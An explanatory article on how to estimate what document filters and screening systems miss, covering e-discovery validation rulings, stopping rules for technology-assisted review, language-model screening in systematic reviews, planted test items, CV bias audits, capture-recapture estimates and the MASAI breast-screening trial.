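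Neither the judge nor the Broiler Chicken order treats a recall figure as a pass mark. The order says that recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but that the importance and novelty of the missed documents also count. Missing a thousand copies of a routine report may matter less than missing one unusual memo. The party doing the review must therefore give the other side any relevant documents found in the sample, unless they are legally privileged.

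In August 2026 a federal court in Washington, D.C., took a narrower view in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*. Berman's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) explains that the parties agreed to sample documents marked as irrelevant but disagreed about two other samples. The court refused the plaintiffs' request to sample documents marked as relevant, because checking these can't reveal what is missing and the rules don't forbid a party from handing over too much.

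The court was right that this sample can't find missing documents, but it can change the recall estimate. Without it, irrelevant documents marked as relevant are counted as found, which makes recall look higher than it is. In the ACEDS example, leaving out the sample would raise estimated recall only from 37% to 40%. In the Redgrave study, the effect would have been large. For every 1,000 documents, the team marked about 120 as relevant, but only 47 of those were (a precision of 39%), and it missed another 26 relevant ones. Counting all 120 as found would have put its recall at about 82% instead of 64%.

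The plaintiffs also wanted to sample documents that had been left out before review began. The court again refused, because the parties had already agreed to sample these before the review and a second sample would be duplicative. This is reasonable if the earlier check is sound, since reviewers' later mistakes don't change what the first search left out. But someone still has to combine the results of the two checks to estimate end-to-end recall.

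Other rulings in 2026 concerned how much the opposing side may see. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a judge in northern California applied the usual standards of reasonableness and proportionality to a review that used generative AI, as Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) says the court refused the plaintiffs' request for details of the process, partly because LinkedIn had already disclosed what an earlier order required. It adds that the court held that such requests need evidence of a "specific deficiency" rather than speculation. DLA Piper (2026) concludes that parties don't have to disclose detailed performance figures without that evidence. This is a problem because the figures might be the best evidence of a deficiency.

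Another judge in the same district resolved a similar problem by ordering a small sample. In Federal Trade Commission v. Uber (No. 25-cv-03477), a separate case from the passengers' lawsuit, Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents as relevant. The FTC thought the reviewers were too strict, while Uber said the search terms had brought in a lot of irrelevant material. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Judge Thomas Hixson said in July that there was no real way to tell "without data". He ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen, non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant when they first trained the software. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because Uber's deadline was 11 days away.

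A sample of 300 rejected documents is too small to measure rare mistakes. Even if the FTC found no relevant documents in the sample, up to 1% of all the rejected documents could still be relevant. But the sample lets the opposing side see what the company counts as relevant. A blind review by the company's own expert can't show this if the expert applies the same narrow standard as the reviewers. The reported recall could then be high even though the opposing side gets little of what it asked for.

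Some parties now agree to stratified sampling without a court order. In July 2026, the lawyers for both sides in an antitrust case over health insurance payments submitted a protocol to a federal court in Massachusetts. It is attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) and uses the same three groups as Broiler Chicken, with 400 documents from each of the first two.

### The case for the simpler test

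Defenders of the elusion test can point out that courts have long accepted it. Berman quotes a 2023 ruling, Deal Genius v. O2COOL, that calls it a "standard quality assurance practice". The law requires only a reasonable search, at a cost in proportion to what is at stake. A company with a small dispute and a few thousand documents may sensibly decide that a long validation exercise isn't worth it.

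American lawyers often cite Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, for the idea that the party searching its own files should choose how to do it, since it knows them best. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes the Insulin ruling as an attempt to balance that principle against the need for reliable validation. Judge Singh was reluctant to impose the other side's methods and did so only because Express Scripts hadn't shown that its own were reasonable.

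The extra reading is a weak objection in a large case. The Broiler Chicken test requires reading 3,000 documents instead of 2,000, which adds a little over three days for one person reading 300 a day. In the ACEDS example, the reviewers have already read a million. Using a senior lawyer as the reader and having to act on a bad result are bigger burdens. Berman warns that a late check of excluded documents could force a party to collect, review and hand over documents again, which is a good reason to test earlier, while there is still time to fix the process.

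Stratified estimates can also make a review look worse than it was. Suppose the expert wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant documents in the unread sample as relevant. Scaled up to four million documents, those errors would inflate the estimate of missed documents by about 40,000. When relevant items are rare, a second expert should check every document the first one marks as relevant. Elusion tests have the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer them.

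A middle course is to draw a single sample from a larger pile. In the Deal Genius ruling, the pile included both the documents reviewers had rejected and those the search terms had missed. In the ACEDS example, a sample of 2,000 documents from the unread and rejected piles combined should contain about 160 relevant ones, mostly from the rejected pile. Estimated recall would then be about 40%, much closer to the stratified figure of 37%, with no extra reading. Lawyers call both versions an "elusion test," so a reported result means little unless they say which documents they sampled.

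### Uses on platforms and in banks

Social media companies use similar samples to estimate how much rule-breaking material their filters let through. Meta, for example, has sampled views of posts, had people check those posts against its rules, and published the share of views that went to violating content, which it calls prevalence. Because this figure is based on views instead of items, a post that a million people see affects it far more than one that ten people see. For very rare violations, a sample may contain so few examples that the company can give only an upper limit.

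That figure measures what the filter wrongly let through, but users also lose posts it wrongly removed. To estimate those, auditors have to draw a random sample of the removed posts and have people judge them again without knowing the software had removed them.

Banks have the same problem with software that looks for money laundering. It typically raises an alert when a customer's transactions exceed some threshold, and investigators look only at the alerts. In below-the-line testing, investigators also examine a sample of activity that fell just short of the threshold. If much of it looks suspicious, the bank can lower the threshold. This is an efficient way to set the threshold, but it won't reveal a kind of laundering that the software scores close to zero. Finding that would take a random sample of the remaining accounts, most of which would be ordinary.

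## Deciding when it is safe to stop reading

A random sample can show how much a finished review missed. People working down a ranked list need to know this before they stop. A stopping rule is a way to decide when they have read enough.

These rules aim either to estimate recall, for example as 76% give or take five points, or to certify it, which means showing only that it has passed a target, such as 80%, with a stated level of confidence. Certifying usually takes much less sampling.

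*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) sorts stopping rules into three families. Sample-based rules check progress against a random sample that people label for the purpose. Interventional rules change the review so that it produces an estimate along the way, for instance by switching to reading documents at random near the end. Reviewers find relevant documents more slowly under these rules, and many can't change how their commercial software picks documents. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as stopping after a long run of irrelevant items, that use only the labels reviewers produce anyway.

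### The cost of an estimate

Only the relevant items in a random sample help to measure recall. For an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the standard calculation assumes the least favourable case, a recall of 50%:

relevant items needed = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

If 1% of the collection is relevant, someone has to read about 38,500 random documents to find 385 relevant ones. That would take one person 128 days at 300 documents a day.

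### Certifying that recall has passed a target

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that a random sample of only 14 relevant documents is enough to certify 80% recall with 95% confidence. Before the review, someone reads randomly chosen documents until they have found 14 relevant ones, which takes about 1,400 documents if 1% of documents are relevant. The main reviewers work down the ranking without knowing which 14 were found, and stop only when they have reached all of them.

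This works because stopping before 80% recall requires all 14 sampled documents to be among the first 80% of relevant documents the reviewers would reach. Each has an 80% chance of being in that group, so the chance that all 14 are is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. With 13 documents, the chance would be 5.5%, which is too high for 95% confidence.

Requiring all 14 can take a lot of reading, because recall at the stopping point would average about 93%, and the last few relevant documents are often far down the ranking. A single sampled document near the bottom, or one mistakenly labelled relevant, could keep people reading almost to the end. In a simulation with about 161,000 news articles, the worst of 100 attempts took 152,324 readings, including the sample.

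A larger sample allows the reviewers to miss some of it. These are the requirements for the same 80% target and 95% confidence:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the reviewers must reach |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 22 | 21 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |

For one moderately difficult topic, the most laborious of 100 attempts took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. The extra sampling saved work overall by letting the reviewers stop earlier. For very rare topics that the ranker found easily, the smallest sample required the least work.

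### Why the first good result is misleading

A simpler rule would be to stop as soon as estimated recall reaches the target. Suppose the sample contains ten relevant documents and the target is 80%. The reviewers check their progress after every batch and stop when they reach eight of the ten. Their actual recall at that point would average only 73%, and it would be below 80% about two times in three.

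Random sampling makes the estimate rise and fall, and the reviewers stop the first time it looks good enough. Statisticians call this sequential bias. Lewis and colleagues avoid it by setting a stricter requirement in advance, such as 45 of 50 documents instead of 40.

Repeating an elusion test until it passes makes a misleading pass more likely, even with a new sample each time. Some teams test the unread pile, go back to reviewing if they find anything relevant, and then test again. Suppose 0.5% of the pile is relevant and each sample has 300 documents. A sample then has a 22% chance of containing nothing relevant. If the team draws five samples and the reading in between barely changes the pile, the chance that at least one contains nothing relevant rises to 72%. An auditor who sees only the final sample can't tell that the team failed earlier tests, so it helps to ask how many samples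 the team drew. The same risk is a good reason to commit to a stopping rule in advance, which the judge in the Insulin case did not require.

### How well rules of thumb work

A graph of relevant documents found against documents read usually climbs steeply and then flattens. Reviewers using the knee method look for the bend and compare the rate of finds before and after it. In the version that Cormack and Grossman tested in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), reviewers stop once they have read at least about 1,000 documents and the earlier rate is at least six times the later one. The required ratio is higher if they have found fewer than 150 relevant documents, because a rate based on a few finds is unreliable.

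Cormack and Grossman tried the knee method on 555 topics from eight collections, counting a review as successful if it reached 70% recall. The method succeeded on at least 93% of the topics in every collection. They compared it with a certification rule that requires reviewers to keep reading until they reach ten randomly chosen relevant documents. On one set of 249 topics, most of which had few relevant documents, the knee method took an average of about 7,600 readings per topic, compared with 170,000 for the certification rule. When relevant documents were plentiful, the knee method sometimes took more readings than the certification rule.

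Those tests used Cormack and Grossman's own ranking software. Yang and colleagues used a different ranker on 45 categories of news articles, with ten runs for each. Against a 70% target, the knee method's typical error was about 18 percentage points, and it cost 2.4 times as much as stopping at the ideal moment. Stopping at the first batch of 200 with 20 or fewer relevant documents had a typical error of 50 points, and making up the shortfall brought the average cost to nearly 14 times the ideal. Waiting for three more batches reduced the error to 35 points.

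Yang and colleagues also propose adding up the ranker's predicted probabilities for the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain. This worked better than the other heuristics for low recall targets and about as well as the knee method for high ones. But the estimate will largely miss any type of document that the ranker wrongly scores near zero. A long run of irrelevant documents could mislead reviewers for the same reason.

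### Language models that screen research papers

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Researchers usually screen thousands of titles and abstracts, then read the promising papers in full. A language model can do the screening instead, and people then read only the papers it accepts.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found very different levels of recall. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers that a model misses. This share ranged from 14% to 100% and was above 50% in 46 of 54 tests.

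Recall depends on both the prompt and the model. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts against four published reviews and found average recall of 83.6%. The prompts with the best combined score for precision and recall had recall of only 72%, so a team that picked a prompt by that score could miss more than a quarter of the relevant studies. Across five reviews, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* found recall of 90% to 100% for two models at the title and abstract stage, but only 77% to 89% for a third.

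Researchers also disagree about how much recall is enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports recall of 67.5% for one model and 80% for another, and concludes that neither should exclude studies by itself. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, which covers two questions about liver disease, had set 80% as its pass mark and treats recall of 82% to 93% as strong support for partly automating screening.

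A perfect result can be weak evidence when there are few relevant studies. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies people eventually selected, along with 96 they didn't need. Even if those 13 were a random sample of the studies the model might face, the same arithmetic as in the certification rule would show only that its recall was at least 79%.

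Many of these tests used models released in 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better. The recall figures also depend on what people had already found. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all four screening workflows excluded the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. Eleven clearly didn't belong in the review, but the researchers decided the other two should have gone on to a full reading. They don't know whether either was eligible, and nobody has read the remaining 196 in full.

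### What Cochrane and its partners advise

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, issued joint guidance with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The guidance, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), says that people should oversee any AI used in a review and report fully on any that makes or suggests judgements. Review authors remain responsible for their reviews. The four organisations also support more detailed recommendations called RAISE.

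In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair explained the updated recommendations to the US National Academies in April 2026. Teams that use AI for screening should test it within their own review, since good results elsewhere may not carry over. Thomas and Hair also say the field has no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform. Cochrane has begun a study, called CESAR, of AI tools in real reviews, which may help set one.

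The guidance on stopping early is more cautious. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and Bond (2024) reported in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that review guidelines did not yet approve of using machine learning to reduce human screening, because of the risk of missing studies. Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, quotes RAISE in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* as calling current stopping criteria "largely overconfident". The EPPI-Centre, a research group at University College London that makes screening software, says the decision to stop early depends largely on whether missing a relevant study is an acceptable risk.

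Testing within the review is difficult when relevant studies are scarce. One of the five reviews in the three-model comparison had only 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records. With so few, certifying 80% recall requires finding nine of them through random screening, instead of 14. But finding nine would mean screening about 1,700 records, or 43% of the total, so a team might reasonably decide to screen everything.

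### When some items matter more than others

A recall target counts every relevant item equally, although one missed study or document may determine the answer. A better test of early stopping may be whether the missing items would have changed the answer.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, checked whether stopping early changes the answer a review gives, using 135 results from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests. One of their questions was whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of the people who have a disease. The studies came from a ranked list, without language-model screening. Stopping after finding 70% of the relevant studies gave a different answer from the full evidence in 15 of the 135 cases.

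The paper's own rule stops the reading when the 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the threshold. It changed the answer in only ten cases, although the reader had found just 42% of the relevant studies on average by then. Methods that found about 98% of the relevant studies changed no answers but required more reading.

The full evidence was inconclusive in about 42% of the cases, so some of the changed answers were probably borderline already. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule is also prone to sequential bias because it checks the interval after every relevant study and stops at the first clear result, which may be due to chance.

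Sometimes a single document is enough to justify stopping. A patent lawyer who finds one earlier description of an invention can advise the client not to file, even if many similar documents remain unread. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, argue that people should keep reading only while the expected benefit of the next document exceeds the cost of reading it.

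Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 10% chance that such a document exists and, if it does, a 1% chance that the next result is one. The next result then has a one in 1,000 chance of settling the question. If wrong advice would leave the client £100,000 worse off than right advice, reading that result is worth £100 on average. Reading it costs only £5, so the lawyer should read it.

Fletcher and Stevenson's formula would value it at only £10 because the formula counts the 10% chance twice, so the lawyer could stop reading too soon. In their experiments, the approach still generally produced better outcomes than rules based on recall, given the costs and benefits they assumed.

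Those costs and benefits are harder to agree on when the reader isn't the one harmed by missed documents. A company searching its own files for documents an opponent requested has an incentive to put a low value on what it might miss. A recall target is cruder, but both sides can check whether the company met it.

Another option is to measure recall separately for different kinds of item. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant routine reports and ten important memos. Finding 800 reports and no memos gives an overall recall of 79%, almost the same as finding 80% of each. Cormack and Grossman suggest squaring each category's shortfall from full recall and averaging the results, so that a perfect score is zero. A review that found 80% of each would score 0.04, while the one that missed every memo would score 0.52.

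On 84 topics where assessors had graded documents by importance, Cormack and Grossman found that the knee method retrieved highly relevant documents more consistently than merely relevant ones, though they call the experiment too small for firm conclusions. Setting a separate target for each category of document would show when a search had missed vital documents, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did. But somebody would have to know which categories to measure, so separate targets wouldn't help with a decisive document of a kind that nobody had thought to look for.

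## Planted items, second searches and later outcomes

Random samples have to be large when relevant items are rare, and they work only if the reader recognises a relevant item. Other methods start from something the auditor already knows. For example, an auditor who plants an item in the collection knows it is relevant, and one who changes only the name on a CV knows its rank shouldn't change.

### Planting known items

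Before the software runs, an auditor can add 50 relevant documents to the collection and then count how many reach the reviewers. Suppose 40 rank above the cutoff and the reviewers mark 36 of those as relevant. The ranker has passed 80% of the planted documents, and the ranker and reviewers together have found 72%. The auditor learns this without reading thousands of set-aside documents to find a few relevant ones. But with only 50 planted documents, the 95% confidence interval around the 80% runs from about 66% to 90%, and the figure applies only to documents like the planted ones.

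Airports plant items every day, many of them using threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots the threat, the system displays a message that it was fictional. The airport records each screener's hit rate, which is the share of planted threats the screener spots, or recall. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

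Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of the doctored images and considered 34% of them unrealistic, because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. They considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was in a tray of loose belongings, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag.

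Screeners would therefore probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats. Among the bag images, the threats that screeners missed most often over a year also tended to look more realistic, although the correlation was weak. Hit rates are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats do better on certification tests.

Covert tests avoid the problem of odd-looking images because real people carry mock weapons into the checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. That failure rate can't be compared with an X-ray hit rate, because it covers the whole checkpoint and the investigators were trying to beat it. In one attempt, an investigator set off a metal detector and staff still missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A planted X-ray image couldn't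 have tested for that, because the fake explosive never went through the X-ray machine. Planted documents likewise can't reveal that somebody failed to collect a phone.

John Roth, the department's inspector general, told the US Senate that the department's head had ordered a plan of action within 24 hours of hearing the first results. Covert tests in 2011 had also found significant weaknesses, so failing a test doesn't always lead to a lasting repair.

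### How planted items affect the people searching

People search differently when they often come across planted items. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among L shapes, with a T in only one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each response, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays.

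In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the extra displays contained just one of those letters, students got better at finding only that letter. A third experiment tracked students' eye movements while one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of the rare targets rose from 68% to 76%, but students didn't inspect more shapes before giving up. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

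These were students looking for letters, and reading documents may work differently. Still, an auditor who plants items for a week may be measuring reviewers who are more alert than usual. If every planted document is a contract, reviewers could also get better at spotting contracts but still miss memos. Planting items is also not always the best way to improve detection. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read every scan.

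The safest test items are probably real ones that turned up by another route, such as a memo that a witness supplied. In the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied, an auditor who wrote test documents containing the word "accident" would have got a reassuring result, while a real letter about an "unfortunate situation" would have shown that the search missed documents worded differently. Using real items also avoids the risk that someone forgets to remove invented ones before the collection becomes evidence. Auditors can also plant errors in AI-drafted text to see whether the person checking it notices them.

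### Changing one feature at a time

In a paired-input test, the auditor compares how a system treats two versions of an item that deserve the same treatment, such as two copies of a CV with different names. The auditor adds each copy in turn to the same pile of applications and compares where it ranks. This doesn't require knowing which items are relevant. A small change in score can make no difference to the outcome, but when many applicants have similar scores, losing two points might move one from 45th to 120th, below a cutoff of 50.

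Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested software. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan applied the method to three language models that ranked CVs by their similarity to a job description. They put different names on more than 500 CVs and found that the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of their tests and female-associated names in 11%. Those models are now old, and their results are weak evidence about current ones.

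*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India. For each job, the researchers wrote a CV with every required qualification, weaker versions with up to three of these removed, and stronger versions with up to three of the employer's preferred qualifications added. They therefore knew the right order in advance, and 15 experts mostly agreed with it.

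To look for caste bias, the researchers gave each CV 80 different names, some with surnames common among groups that India's constitution protects. Scores and shortlisting did not differ significantly between the groups overall, but individual scores sometimes differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same IT job when the CV was complete, but 55 and 78 when the same two qualifications were missing. The gaps went in both directions, and the researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the cause may be erratic scoring rather than caste, although erratic scoring can also keep an applicant from getting an interview.

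Roy and colleagues also tested whether the order of candidates mattered. They showed the models four candidates in all 24 possible orders, so each candidate appeared in each place six times, always against the same three rivals. The models were most likely to pick the strongest candidate from last place, and the likelihood fell as that candidate moved towards the top. A model that ignored order would have picked the strongest candidate equally often from every place.

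With only two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it appeared second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it appeared first, though some of their other answers may have been ties. People usually favour the top of a list, so an auditor who knows only about human position bias might look for the wrong pattern.

An employer could show candidates to the model in several random orders and average the results. Trying every order is impractical even for a short list, because ten candidates can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

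Scoring each CV separately removes the problem of order, but the cutoff can then hide real differences. For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5. When the researchers asked the model only whether to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time. A paired test can therefore use a change that should affect the result as well as one that shouldn't. Neither kind of test estimates recall. Changing a name also leaves other clues to someone's background, such as a school or a club.

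### Estimating the total from two searches

Suppose one team searches a collection and finds 80 relevant items, while a second team, working separately, finds 60. They have 48 in common. The second team has found 48 of the first team's 80 items, or 60%. If those 80 are no easier for the second team to find than the rest, it has also found about 60% of all the relevant items. Its 60 items are then 60% of the total, which must be about 100:

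estimated total = found by first × found by second ÷ found by both = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the teams have found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different items, so about 8 remain unfound. With numbers this small, the true figure could be anywhere from none to about 16 through chance alone. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count wildlife. The ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

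The calculation assumes that an item the first team missed is no harder for the second team to find than any other. Searchers often miss the same kinds of items, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 200 relevant documents exist, and only half use the obvious words. Each team finds 80 of the 100 obvious documents and 20 of the 100 others. If which ones they find within each half is random, they will have about 68 in common, made up of 64 obvious documents and 4 others. The formula gives a total of 147. The teams have found 132 documents between them, so they would think they had missed 15, when the true number is 68.

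Documents that neither team could find don't affect the calculation. If another 50 relevant documents in the first example used a code word that nobody knew, the teams would still find 80 and 60, with 48 in common, and the estimate would still be 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches mostly emails and another searches mostly spreadsheets, they will find few of the same items, even if together they find nearly everything.

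Two searches that agree may be making the same mistakes. This may have happened in the scoping review, where all four workflows excluded the same 209 records. An auditor should choose a second search that works differently from the first, such as asking employees where they would look, and keep the two teams from seeing each other's results. Comparing two radiologists' verdicts wouldn't work if the second could see the first one's, as the second normally can in the part of Sweden where researchers ran the breast-screening trial described below.

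### Chao's estimator

With several searches, an auditor can count how many of them found each item. If many items turned up only once, others probably didn't turn up at all. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao turns this into a number:

estimated missed items = (items found exactly once)² ÷ (2 × items found exactly twice)

If the searches found 92 different items, 20 of them once and 25 twice, the estimated number missed is 20² ÷ (2 × 25) = 8. When some items are harder to find than others, this estimate tends to be a minimum, so the true number could be much higher.

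Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, use the idea to decide when people can stop reading a ranked pile. They replace the single ranker with a group of models so they can count repeated finds. The software estimates how many relevant documents exist, and people can stop once they have found enough of them.

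Bron and colleagues compared two versions of the estimator with other stopping rules in simulated reviews, and they report that their rule performed well on several datasets. Even with these results, models that learn from the same reader's labels may all rank the same unusual documents low, and Chao's formula would then underestimate what is missing.

Bron and colleagues describe a simpler rule in which people estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample and read until they have found that many. If the estimate is even slightly too high, they may never reach it and will have to read the entire pile. Updating the estimate as they read should make this less likely.

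### Clues that something is missing

A missing attachment is one sign that another document should exist. There are others: a reply may quote a message that nobody has, or a report may cite an earlier draft. An auditor can list these references and look for each one.

Suppose the documents that reached the lawyers cite 200 others. The auditor finds 170 of these among the documents the lawyers have, 20 in the set-aside pile and 10 nowhere. The filter may have set aside the 20 by mistake. Somebody apparently failed to collect the other 10, and no sample of the set-aside pile could have revealed that.

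If a search finds 170 of 200 cited documents, its recall across all relevant documents may not be 85%. People are more likely to cite a formal report than a casual email, and a conversation that nobody mentioned again won't be among the 200. Some of the 30 missing documents may also be irrelevant or legally privileged.

Gaps in dates can also point to missing documents. A committee that met every month should have minutes for March, and a manager who sent a dozen emails every working day probably didn't stop for a fortnight without a reason. The reason may be a holiday or routine deletion, so the auditor should check the full collection before blaming the filter. If the manager's emails from that fortnight are in the collection but none reached the lawyers, people may have started using a code name that the software didn't recognise.

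An auditor can use these clues to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much is missing. They can also matter in court, because a cited report that never arrived is the kind of specific evidence the judge in the LinkedIn case wanted.

### When only selected items have outcomes

Auditors can also wait to see what happens to the items, but as with the rejected grant proposals, outcomes may exist only for the selected ones. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed this selective labels problem in 2017, using decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Courts can see whether released defendants return, but not whether jailed defendants would have. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have similar records isn't reliable, because the judge may have seen something in court that the records don't include.

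Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that works when some judges are more lenient than others but hear similar cases. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The researcher takes the first judge's 90 and has an algorithm choose ten more to jail. Because the first judge released the remaining 80, their outcomes are on record, and the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 the second judge released.

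An auditor could do something similar if one recruiter reads the top 100 applications and another reads only the top 50 for comparable jobs. The first recruiter's results would show what the second might be missing among applicants ranked 51st to 100th, but not among those ranked lower, whom neither recruiter reads.

Doctors call a similar problem verification bias. Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 80 of these and 500 healthy people. Everyone it flags has a biopsy, along with a random 5% of the 9,420 people it clears. Those random biopsies should find about one of the 20 cases the test missed. If we count only people who had biopsies, the test appears to have caught 80 of 81 cases, or 99%, when it actually caught 80%.

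If the 5% were chosen at random, each case in that group represents about 20 people, so the corrected estimate is 80 out of 100. If doctors had instead chosen the people who looked ill, multiplying by 20 would give far too many missed cases.

### Giving a few set-aside items full attention

A random sample can correct selective labels in the same way. The organisation takes a few random items from below the cutoff and treats them exactly like the selected ones, preferably without telling the people who handle them which ones they are. This gives an actual outcome for each item, such as whether an applicant passes an interview, rather than the reviewer's opinion that an elusion sample gives.

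Suppose a recruiter normally considers the top 50 of 1,000 applicants. The employer also interviews 20 of the other 950 at random, and two of them pass. The best estimate is that 10% of the 950, or 95 applicants, would have passed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the employer did this for ten similar vacancies and 20 out of 200 people passed, the interval would narrow to between 6% and 15%.

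As with unread documents, an employer can sample more heavily near the cutoff, as long as it includes some applicants from the bottom. If it interviews one in 10 applicants near the cutoff and one in 100 near the bottom, each successful applicant counts as 10 or 100 in the estimate, so one success near the bottom would change the result a great deal.

Rare successes take longer to measure. The "la Caixa" Foundation removed 76 grant proposals in 2025. If one in 25 of them would have won funding, a random ten sent to peer review would have a 66% chance of including no winners. The reviewers' scores would be useful sooner, because every reviewed proposal gets one.

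### The MASAI trial

Researchers can also use outcomes that other people record regardless of what the software selected. In child protection, they have used hospital records this way. In breast screening, they can count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

The largest such test of AI discussed here is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and reports early results for about 80,000 of the women. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. With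 AI, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas.

A radiologist therefore looked at every examination, and the software withheld only the second reading. The radiologists could see the scores, and the researchers hoped to use the resulting bias. They expected low scores to discourage unnecessary follow-up and high scores to make radiologists more alert.

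*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the amount of reading for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
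| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so sensitivity with AI is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers at screening, without a significant increase in false alarms.

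The trial's main purpose was to check that less reading didn't lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI procedure therefore met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer tumours that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise more advanced (38 compared with 48), though the researchers present these differences as descriptive only.

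An interval cancer doesn't always mean that the person who read the scan made a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible at the time or grown afterwards.

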